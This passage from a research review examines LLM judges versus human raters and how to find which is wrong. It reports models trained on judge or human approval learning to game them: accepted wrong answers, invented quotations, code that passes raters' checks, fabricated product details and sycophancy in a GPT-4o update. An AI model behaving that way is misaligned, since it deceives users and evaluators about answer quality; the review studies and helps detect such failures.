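| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The judge accepted more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy rose by no more than four points at any stage. Most of the wrong answers it accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

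As a control, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The 1.5B model then gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge had caused its lack of progress. The 0.5B model made no clear gain even with this reward, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge. However, its collapse to 2% or 9% happened only with weak judges.

Wang mainly asked what determines how quickly and how far a judge goes wrong. The results went against one theory, that it depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the model in training. The gap was larger for the 0.5B model with the 3B judge than for the 1.5B model with the 7B judge, so under that theory the 0.5B model should have taken at least as long to mislead its judge. Instead, it was 3.5 times faster to reach the point where the judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have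 rejected.

The judge's own accuracy was a better predictor of how many previously rejected errors it would come to accept. Wang measured accuracy as how often a judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one, and it correlated at −0.69 with the share of those errors accepted. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and 12 pairings are too few to rule out the ability gap as a cause. Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of similar size differed widely between families. Late in training with the 0.5B model, judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters had come to accept 37% (Qwen), 67% (Llama) or 85% (OLMo-2) of the errors they had previously rejected.

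These are small models by 2026 standards, and judges that reason would probably catch many of the arithmetic mistakes. Such judges might also fail in other ways, as in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study.

Testing a trained model with a different judge is a precaution that works only sometimes. Wang had a Llama judge grade wrong answers that had misled the Qwen judges. The answers that had misled the weakest Qwen judge hardly affected the Llama judge, but those that had misled the two stronger ones had some success. Errors that a good judge misses may be harder for any judge to notice. Wang reports that in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the errors also misled judges from other families.

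### When people liked the result too

Training on a judge's preferences doesn't always produce a gap between model-judged and human-judged win rates. Human raters confirmed the improvement in the model that Weng and colleagues trained, and in *Moloch's Bargain* the judge and human raters gave almost the same win rate.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts for a simulated audience. GPT-4o-mini played 20 members of the public with different biographies, each of whom read two versions and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the version that the majority preferred. In one variant, they also trained it on the audience's comments.

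After Llama 3.1 8B was trained with comments, its sales pitches had a win rate of 55.9% against the original model's, as judged by the simulated customers. El and Zou then showed real people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

This is good evidence that a gain with a simulated audience can carry over to people, but the near-perfect match is partly luck. El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 participants and about 19 people judged each pair. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the 925 choices would carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the 95% interval would be 49% to 63%. The human test also covered only one model and one of the three tasks.

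The training was also much milder than in the studies where the judge and people disagreed. The model learned from the better of two pitches in a single pass through the data, whereas Liu, Yu and colleagues' chatbots were trained for hundreds of steps to earn higher rewards from their judge. By Gao and colleagues' measure, picking the better of two answers gives a *d*² of about 0.2, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,024. With so little selection, a judge's unusual errors have little chance to accumulate.

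A pitch can also sell better without being a better answer. An automatic check flagged 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misrepresenting the product, up from 2.3%. The increase was small overall but larger for the Qwen model, from 0.9% to between 1.3% and 1.4%. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product information did not mention the material. The participants saw only the two pitches, so they could not have known that this detail was invented. Training on human approval can therefore reward such inventions, just as training on a judge's approval can.

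## When are the human raters wrong?

A rater is wrong, rather than just expressing a preference, if they would withdraw their choice after learning the facts, taking more time or gaining the needed expertise. Some raters lack the facts, such as shoppers who can't know from a sales pitch alone that one of its details is invented, but raters also make mistakes with the facts in front of them. Researchers can count errors directly when a question has a known answer. Otherwise they need a second opinion, which is weaker evidence because the second person may be wrong too.

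### Questions with a known answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-stage training with a reward model described earlier. The researchers trained small models for two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem.

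For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's assessments of similar arguments. They had too few human assessments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their raters, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

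People then assessed answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers, freelancers hired through Upwork, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. Three to five people without a time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions. A program was correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

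| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, assessments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, so nearly all of the added approval was undeserved. In the second row, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

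The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A few gullible raters don't explain it either, because 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained.

The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and it argued more consistently. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the raters relied on their own tests. In one example, both the trained and original models wrote incorrect programs. The trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed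 58.3% of the full set, but its errors were easier to catch.

Later work questioned whether this training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published code and found that it cut the stories short before the reading model saw them. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, and none of the story. Under those conditions, the model could still learn to sound convincing even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

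Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a reward model based on human preferences. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again, the model learned little beyond guessing. The original researchers told them that limited information was a realistic part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention this. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions.

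These faults matter a great deal for the question of whether ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. They matter less for the question of how accurate the raters are, because the raters had the passage and still accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers. However, the share of answers that raters wrongly approve also depends on how often the model is wrong. If raters accept 70% of wrong answers, they wrongly approve 35% of all answers from a model that is wrong half the time, and just under 20% from one that is wrong 28% of the time.

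Three minutes was also very little time, since a passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words and most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read it. The reading task therefore compares hurried people with unhurried ones. This is still relevant to win rates because people who vote on public websites may spend only a minute on a comparison, as Wen and colleagues note. But the study had no language-model judge, so it doesn't show that one would have done better, and the reward models also gave the misleading answers high scores.

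### Second opinions on disputed cases

Many tasks have no answer key, but a new reviewer can look at the cases where a person and a model judge disagreed. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, did this at TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. The systems answered questions and cited a source passage for each sentence. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all, and GPT-4o did the same.

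The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. A new human reviewer assessed a random sample of the disputed pairs from scratch. The reviewer's label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original assessor's 31% of the time. With three possible labels, a reviewer choosing at random would match each side a third of the time, so the original labels did no better than chance on the disputed pairs.

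If the reviewer was always right, and if GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o was correct on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%. These assumptions are generous, since a single reviewer can be wrong. The reviewer was also more lenient than the assessors, calling half of the disputed sentences fully supported. GPT-4o labelled about half of them partly supported, while the assessors found no support in 47%. Some of the reviewer's agreement with GPT-4o may therefore come from a similar threshold for support rather than from closer reading.

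Some of the assessors' mistakes are beyond dispute. In one case, the assessor found no support for the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the passage gave both their ages as 19. According to Thakur and colleagues, assessors often overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Occasionally they also marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't mention its claim, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and it gave partial credit to passages that were merely on the same subject.

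In 2026, another review tested the labels of three public benchmarks that researchers use to measure how accurate judges are. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-6 with JEV, a typed decision model of the kind described earlier. From 990 items, they took all 163 on which at least one of the two contradicted the benchmark's label, and added 20 on which both agreed with it. A member of the team decided each case without seeing the label or either verdict. The most revealing cases are those where both judges had contradicted the label:

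| Benchmark | Cases | Reviewer confirmed the label | Reviewer confirmed the judges | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (is the answer supported by the evidence?) | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench (which answer is correct?) | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

On HaluEval, the label was wrong in 24 of the 26 cases. In 23 of those 24, it marked an answer as a hallucination although the evidence supported the answer. The 26 cases are a selected group, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is much lower. The review changed 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels, or 12%.

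Those errors were enough to change the winner. Under the original labels, JEV was right on 87.5% of the 240 items and GPT-6 on 86.7%. Under the corrected labels, GPT-6 led by 98.3% to 95.8%. JEV's original lead of 0.8 points could have been chance, but the 95% interval for GPT-6's lead under the corrected labels, 0.4 to 5.0 points, excludes zero.

Some of these labels were not human verdicts. HaluEval supplies one correct and one hallucinated answer for each question, so many of the wrong labels probably arose when the benchmark was built. This is only indirect evidence about human-judged experiments, but it shows that labels researchers treat as the truth can be wrong often enough to reverse a close result.

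The labels were much more reliable on JudgeBench, whose questions cover mathematics, code, logic and expert knowledge. GPT-6 and JEV disagreed on 69 of those items. The reviewer agreed with the label on 57, found no clear answer on 11 and rejected the label on one.

Li, Miao and colleagues list weaknesses in their review. They used Claude Fable 5.1 instead of a second human reviewer, and one of the authors then decided the 39 cases where Claude and the first reviewer disagreed. People made every final decision, but nobody rechecked the cases where the two agreed. Any mistake that Claude and the reviewer both made would have gone unnoticed, which could favour verdicts that language models tend to share.

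### Raters who saw the judge's reasons

In the MT-Bench experiment by Zheng and colleagues, raters who had disagreed with GPT-4's judgment then saw its explanation. They considered the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

The 34% of cases fit the definition of human error fairly well, since the raters gave up their original choice after reading more about the answers. If they had all switched to GPT-4's choice, its agreement with the raters would have risen from 85% to about 90%, excluding ties. In at least another 41% of cases, raters accepted GPT-4's reasons but kept their own preference, which looks more like divided opinion than a mistake.

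Persuasion may account for part of the 34%. GPT-4 writes fluent explanations whether or not its verdict is correct, and the raters did not see an equally fluent argument for their original choice. Raters who had agreed with GPT-4 saw no argument against their choice, so reconsidering could only increase agreement with GPT-4. A fair test would have shown every rater the best argument for each answer.

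GPT-4's explanations were unreliable in 2023. Zheng and colleagues had it judge wrong answers to ten math questions, showing the answers to each question in two orders, and it accepted the wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem alone, but the answers it was judging misled it. Telling it to reason step by step reduced the errors to six, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to three.

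Seeing the judge's label without any reasons probably influences people too. In a second part of the TREC study, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% when they hadn't seen it. The topics were different, though, and may have been easier. When assessors overruled the label, the new reviewer still agreed with GPT-4o more often than with them, by 52% to 37%. Their corrections were evidently not much better than their independent judgments, even though people presumably have a good reason when they overrule a label they have just seen.

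### Confident answers

A confident tone misleads raters. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five models to write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, sounding cautious and unsure in some answers and authoritative in others. Crowd workers, who were told to use Wikipedia or Google, then checked the answers for factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

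| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Their ranking of the three sets of answers by error rate was exactly the reverse of the researchers' ranking.

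The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers' percentages seem to rest on only 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The crowd's figures may be low partly because the researchers used the majority verdict of several workers, so an error that only one worker noticed would not count. But they did this for all three tones, so it can't easily explain why the crowd reported fewer errors as the tone became more confident.

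Cautious answers may also have been more accurate because they were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters who prefer a longer, confident answer get more information along with more errors. They may consider that a fair exchange, but they are mistaken if they believe the confident answer is also more accurate.

Raters' overall impression of an answer can also affect how they judge its individual qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some workers an answer that belonged to a different question. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though the mismatch didn't make it less accurate. Separate scores for accuracy and usefulness are therefore not fully independent.

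A separate group of workers rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, but this doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more confident.

### Agreeable answers

Users also like answers that agree with them. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,200 Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how much each of 29 properties mattered to users and to 32 language models. It measured this as the probability of preferring an answer that is better on one property and equal on the rest, so 50% means indifference.

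When a user's message expressed an opinion, users valued support for that opinion most, while freedom from severe errors counted most in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. When the message contained a mistake or a biased assumption, correcting it counted most in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments but mattered little to users. Users clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted that it couldn't do something.

Users were also less sensitive to errors than GPT-4 Turbo. All else being equal, they chose the answer with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the model. For moderate errors, the figures were 52% and 58%, and minor errors made no difference to either. This comparison favours GPT-4 Turbo, because the researchers used the same model to find the errors. It would favour answers without the errors it could recognise and miss the ones it couldn't. Four of the researchers checked a sample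 and agreed with 85% of the errors it had found, so the comparison is still informative, but the true difference is probably smaller.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days began to restore the previous version because the new one was sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, yet users had approved of it in testing. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

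Automatic tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

A user who gives a thumbs-up rates a single reply, and one flattering reply can be pleasant. The fault becomes obvious only after many conversations, or when the model praises a plan that the user ought to abandon. At least some of the early approval was therefore a human error, because people withdrew it after more experience. A larger trial of the same kind might not have helped, since more votes reduce random error but not a bias that the voters share. Although Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the reading experiment, they accept that training on user feedback has taught deployed models to mislead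 people. They distinguish this from training on the verdicts of paid annotators, who have no personal stake in the answer.

### What specialists notice

Model judges are also worse than people at some tasks, particularly when the people are experts. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 questions in their own field, each expert compared an answer by GPT-4o with one by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

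| Field | GPT-4 and the experts | GPT-4 told to act as an expert | Agreement among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Mental health | 60% | 64% | 72% |

GPT-4's percentages are all multiples of four, which is consistent with the researchers having compared it with the experts' majority choice on 25 questions in each field. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by one question in each field. The last column would then be too low a baseline, because it compares the experts only with one another. A single expert would probably agree with the majority between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how evenly the experts split on each question. GPT-4's average of 62% is below that range, although with only 50 questions its margin of error is about 13 points.

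The experts' comments are more informative than these percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to a misleading statement about carbohydrates. The experts also noticed outdated diet advice, treatments without good evidence, and mistakes about allergens. GPT-4's explanations often left out such problems and instead repeated details from the answer or praised it for following the instructions.

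GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts wanted simple language that a client could follow. One psychologist worried that too much information might distress a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A judge without clinical experience could easily mistake a simple, less detailed answer for an incomplete one.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that model judges may follow lay people's tastes because developers train language models mostly on lay people's preferences. If they are right, a judge could agree well with crowd workers and still be a poor substitute for a dietitian. Agreement measured on everyday questions would then be weak evidence of how well the judge assesses medical advice.

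GPT-4 is an old judge, and newer models have far more medical knowledge. In the JEV review, GPT-6 was right on nearly all the disputed questions that had a clear answer. But the psychologists objected to advice because of its likely effect on a patient, which is much harder to test. Expert judgments aren't fully reliable either, since two experts disagreed in about a quarter of comparisons.

Expertise and time seem to matter more than whether the evaluator is a person or a model. Hurried readers accepted most of the wrong answers about a long passage, and crowd workers missed errors that the researchers found by checking carefully. The TREC assessors were trained and still overlooked plain statements in short passages. But their task was tedious and repetitive, which suits a model better than a person.

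### A mistake or an unwelcome preference?

Human raters are wrong when they would have chosen differently if they were better informed. A preference the experimenter doesn't share is not an error in itself, so a rater who likes short answers, bullet points, or a friendly tone has made no mistake.

A user who picks a confident answer over a cautious one is making an error if the confident answer is false and the user wanted the truth, but is expressing a preference if both answers are correct and the user finds hedging tiresome. Researchers can't tell which it is from the votes alone. Similarly, the DSArena users who chose reports with better charts over reports that the judges considered more correct made an error only if the analysis in the chosen reports really was worse and they would have cared.

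Human raters who dislike responses that admit a limit may likewise be right or wrong. If a model has no access to today's weather and says so, a user who prefers an invented forecast is making a mistake. But if the model could have answered and declined out of excessive caution, the user has good reason to prefer a response that helped.

Li, Zhou and colleagues found that users disliked it when a model admitted its limits, especially when their own request was unsafe. Many of these users presumably knew what they wanted and would not have changed their minds given more facts or time. A developer may still have good reasons to train the model to refuse such requests. In that case, the human win rate accurately measures what users prefer, and the developer has decided that safety matters more. Replacing the raters with a judge that rewards refusals would bring the win rate closer to the developer's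 policy but would not correct a human error.

Even a careful review can't sort every dispute into right and wrong. In 36 of the 183 final decisions in the JEV study, the reviewer found both answers acceptable, found neither acceptable, or couldn't tell. On RewardBench, where the question is which answer is better rather than which is correct, the human reviewer and Claude agreed on only 58% of the cases.

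## How can one find out which side is wrong?

Five tests help to find the fault. Those that take the least work should come first, because their results can make the others unnecessary. An invented experiment shows how the tests work. A model judge compares a new model with its predecessor on 2,000 pairs of answers and gives the new model a win rate of 62%. On another 200 pairs, which human raters also assess, the judge gives the new model 64% and the raters give it 55%, with no ties. Both favour the new model on 89 of these pairs and the old one on 51. Of the other 60, only the judge favours the new model on 39, and only the raters do on 21.

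### Check the gap against chance

If the judge and the raters did not differ systematically, the 60 disagreements would split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 39 to 21 would then happen about once in 35 experiments, so the nine-point gap is probably real. A split of 33 to 27 could easily be chance, and the money would be better spent on more human votes than on a search for biases. The comparison is valid only if both win rates use the same rule for ties.

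Repeating the judge's verdicts can't replace this check, because even a judge that always repeats itself would have a different win rate on a new set of prompts. Han and Kim had their five judges decide about 500 comparisons three times each. The least consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in 81% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in every case.

### Compare on questions with a known answer

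The next step is to add pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong, such as solutions to mathematics problems or programs that can be checked with tests. If the raters pick the correct answer more often than the judge, the judge is at fault, at least on questions of this kind. If the judge does better, the raters are making mistakes. If both do equally well, the gap probably comes from something other than correctness. The raters need the same time limit as in the main experiment, because with more time they would be more careful than they were when they voted.

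*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of judges measure how well they match human preferences. Such tests can't identify human errors, because a judge loses points when it is right and the raters are wrong.

The known answers must come from somewhere other than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that scoring models against a judge's own answers can reverse their ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and all are right wherever the judge is right. They can then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. On those questions, a model loses a point for each correct answer because it contradicts the judge, so the best model comes last. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but the ranking of ten leading models on a general knowledge test still changed considerably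 when Dorner and colleagues marked them against Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right.

### Change one feature and keep the content

If correctness doesn't explain the gap, an experimenter can edit one feature of the answers and have both sides judge them again. In the invented experiment, someone removes the headings and bullet points from all the answers. The judge's win rate for the new model falls from 64% to 57%, and the raters' falls from 55% to 54%. The gap shrinks from nine points to three, which suggests formatting caused about six of the nine. But each gap has a standard error of almost four points, so 200 pairs are too few to be confident about this.

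Human raters have to see the edited answers too, because a preference they share with the model judge can't explain the disagreement. These should be new raters, since the original ones may remember their earlier choices.

Editing the answers and judging them again shows what moved the verdicts, but not always which side was wrong. A label naming the author doesn't change an answer's quality, so a verdict that changes with the label is a measurement failure. In the news-summary experiments in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, swapping the labels reversed some judges' preference for their own summaries. Headings, however, can make an answer easier to use, so if the judge favors them more than the human raters do, the experimenter still has to decide whose preference should count.

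Edits can also have side effects. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that small changes meant to hide an answer's author made judges more accurate, but that some kinds of change didn't help and judges were sensitive to such changes in general. A neutral edit, such as replacing a few words with synonyms in both answers, shows how many verdicts change for no good reason. Where editing is impractical, the length regression and the self-preference control described earlier can be used instead, though both rest on more assumptions.

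### Have a blind reviewer settle the disputes

The most direct way to find out which side is wrong is adjudication, in which a reviewer compares the two answers without knowing what the judge or the raters chose. The reviewer should also see some pairs on which both sides agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones. Without these agreed pairs, which the TREC review lacked, the reviewer can't catch mistakes that both sides share.

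Suppose the reviewer sees all 60 disputed pairs and 60 of the 140 undisputed ones. On the disputed pairs, the reviewer sides with the raters 40 times and with the judge 20 times, in the same proportion whichever model the raters chose. The new model then wins 27 of the disputed pairs. If every undisputed verdict were correct, the new model would win 116 of the 200 pairs, or 58%, and the raters would be 90% accurate and the judge 80%. But the reviewer also overturns six of the 60 undisputed verdicts checked. If 10% of all undisputed verdicts are wrong, the new model's win rate falls to about 56%, the raters' accuracy to 83%, and the judge's to 73%.

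In this case the raters' 55% is much closer to the reviewed result than the judge's 64%. The raters were wrong on about a third of the disputed pairs, but their errors, unlike the judge's, largely cancelled out.

A single reviewer may be mistaken or have unusual tastes, so a second should review at least some of the same pairs. If the two agree on the controls but hardly ever on the disputed pairs, opinion is probably divided and neither the judge nor the raters are wrong. Reviewers also need to be able to answer that both choices are acceptable, as they often had to in the JEV review.

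### Give the raters more time, sources or expertise

A reviewer's opinion doesn't show whether the original raters would change their choices. Experimenters can test this by letting the raters vote again with more time, a reference text or a search engine.

People also change their minds for no particular reason, so half of the disputed pairs should go back to the raters without help. If 14 of 30 votes change with help and five of 30 change without it, the help changed about 30% of the votes. Votes that the help moves towards the judge's choice indicate human error. If votes change no more often with help than without it, the raters probably have a stable preference that the judge doesn't share. The test should also include some undisputed pairs, because changes to disputed votes can only bring the raters closer to the judge.

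The help should consist of facts rather than the judge's explanation, which argues for only one side, as it did in the MT-Bench experiment.

More time does not give raters expert knowledge, such as a dietitian's, so experimenters who want to test the effect of expertise have to recruit experts to judge the same pairs. If the experts agree with the model judge, the original raters probably lacked knowledge. If the experts agree with the original raters, the model judge has a problem that lay people could see.

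### Causes, patterns and deciding tests

| Possible cause | Telltale pattern | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Disagreements split about evenly between the models | Collect more pairs with both human and judge verdicts |
| Ties | The gap changes sharply when ties count as half wins | Recount both sides with one rule |
| Length or format | The gap is large where the answers differ in this feature and small where they match | Edit the feature and keep the content |
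| Self-preference | The gap appears mainly with judges related to one of the models | Swap the author labels, or substitute equally poor answers by other models |
| Training on the judge's verdicts | The gap grows as training goes on | Use known answers before and after training |
| A judge that can't assess the answers | Verdicts change with the order of the answers, especially on hard questions | Use known answers |
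| Human error | Raters favour confident, agreeable or hard-to-check answers | Use known answers, then let raters vote again with more time and sources |
| Divided opinion | Raters split on the same pairs that the judge and the majority dispute | Collect several votes per pair and use two reviewers |
| A stable difference in taste | Raters agree with each other and keep their votes | Let raters vote again with the facts |

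Several faults can occur in one experiment. A judge may overvalue length while the raters overlook errors, and the two can cancel out and leave no visible gap between the win rates.

### Why agreement among judges proves little

When there are no human votes, researchers often check a result with a second model judge from a different company. Han and Kim tested this practice and registered their predictions before collecting the main results. One prediction was that rankings would hold up when the judge changed, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8 against the human ranking, but the median was 0.67.

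They also predicted that a winner named by two judges would match the voters' choice more often than one named by a single judge. For three low-cost judges from different companies, the match rate did rise on average, from 80% to 90%. But the whole improvement came from removing the mistakes of GPT-6 Luna, the judge that agreed least with the voters. When Luna had to agree with another judge, only eight of 23 contests still had a winner, and seven of those winners were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including the one contest that both got wrong. Without human votes, an experimenter can't tell whether requiring two judges to agree has removed one judge's mistakes or left in mistakes that both share.

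The evidence is limited because it depends on one weak judge running without reasoning. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing part of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Adding judges didn't help. A majority vote of all five had a tau of 0.78, below the 0.89 of the two best judges alone. The larger models weren't a safer choice either. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had a tau of 0.67, possibly because they give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, although the study didn't test this.

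Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Ding (2026) argues in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that agreement can come from a shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb or a preference for an answer's position. Kohli (2026) measured how much this matters in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The 1,000 items came from a dataset with 100 human labels per item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

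The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula given earlier for repeated votes on the same pair, nine such judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes, and no number of further judges like them could raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

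Kohli found that differences in item difficulty explained little of the shortfall. But people disagreed a great deal on a third of the items, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings. A panel that shares a minority reading will still fail to predict what most people say.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared three kinds of agreement on the same answers: between judges, between people, and between judges and people. Three people and five judges, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two sets of scores:

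| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues treat the criteria in the top two rows as subjective. On these criteria, the model judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Most of that difference disappeared for task quality, where a rater can check whether the answer meets the task's requirements. The high agreement between model judges therefore reflects something they only partly share with people.

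Averaging many judges removes their individual noise but leaves what they have in common. For a large panel of judges like these five, the correlation between the panel's average and one person's scores would be the judge–person correlation divided by the square root of the judge–judge correlation. For acceptable language, that is 0.207 / √0.356, or 0.35. An unlimited panel of judges would predict a person's scores about as well as one other person does. A large panel of people would reach a correlation of 0.60. On task quality, the same calculation gives 0.57 for judges and 0.69 for people.

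In a separate benchmark of medical advice, the judges picked the better of two answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. This difference is harder to interpret because the data don't show how well the people agreed among themselves. The main results also rest on a single checkable criterion, and the gap varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost absent in Telugu.

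Noise in human votes can make a consensus among judges look less reliable than it is. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which twelve judges decided 1,460 comparisons from its website. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Each comparison had only one voter, so part of the disagreement could be due to that voter's mistake or unusual taste. This could also explain part of Han and Kim's own finding that the three low-cost judges all opposed the voter in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if they had disagreed with the voter independently. An odd vote would put all three in opposition even if none of them had made an error.

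### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who do have some human labels can ask whether the judge is a good enough replacement for one of the people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical test. It needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with that person, and the share who agree with the judge.
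2. Count how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the omitted rater does, and how often the omitted rater matches them at least as well as the judge does.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the rater's figure minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
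4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters in this sense.

The allowance can decide the result, because it lets the judge pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces. Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge does at least as well as the omitted rater on 78, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 80. The judge clearly beats this rater with an allowance of 0.2 (t = 2.8), but not with an allowance of 0.1 (t = 1.2).

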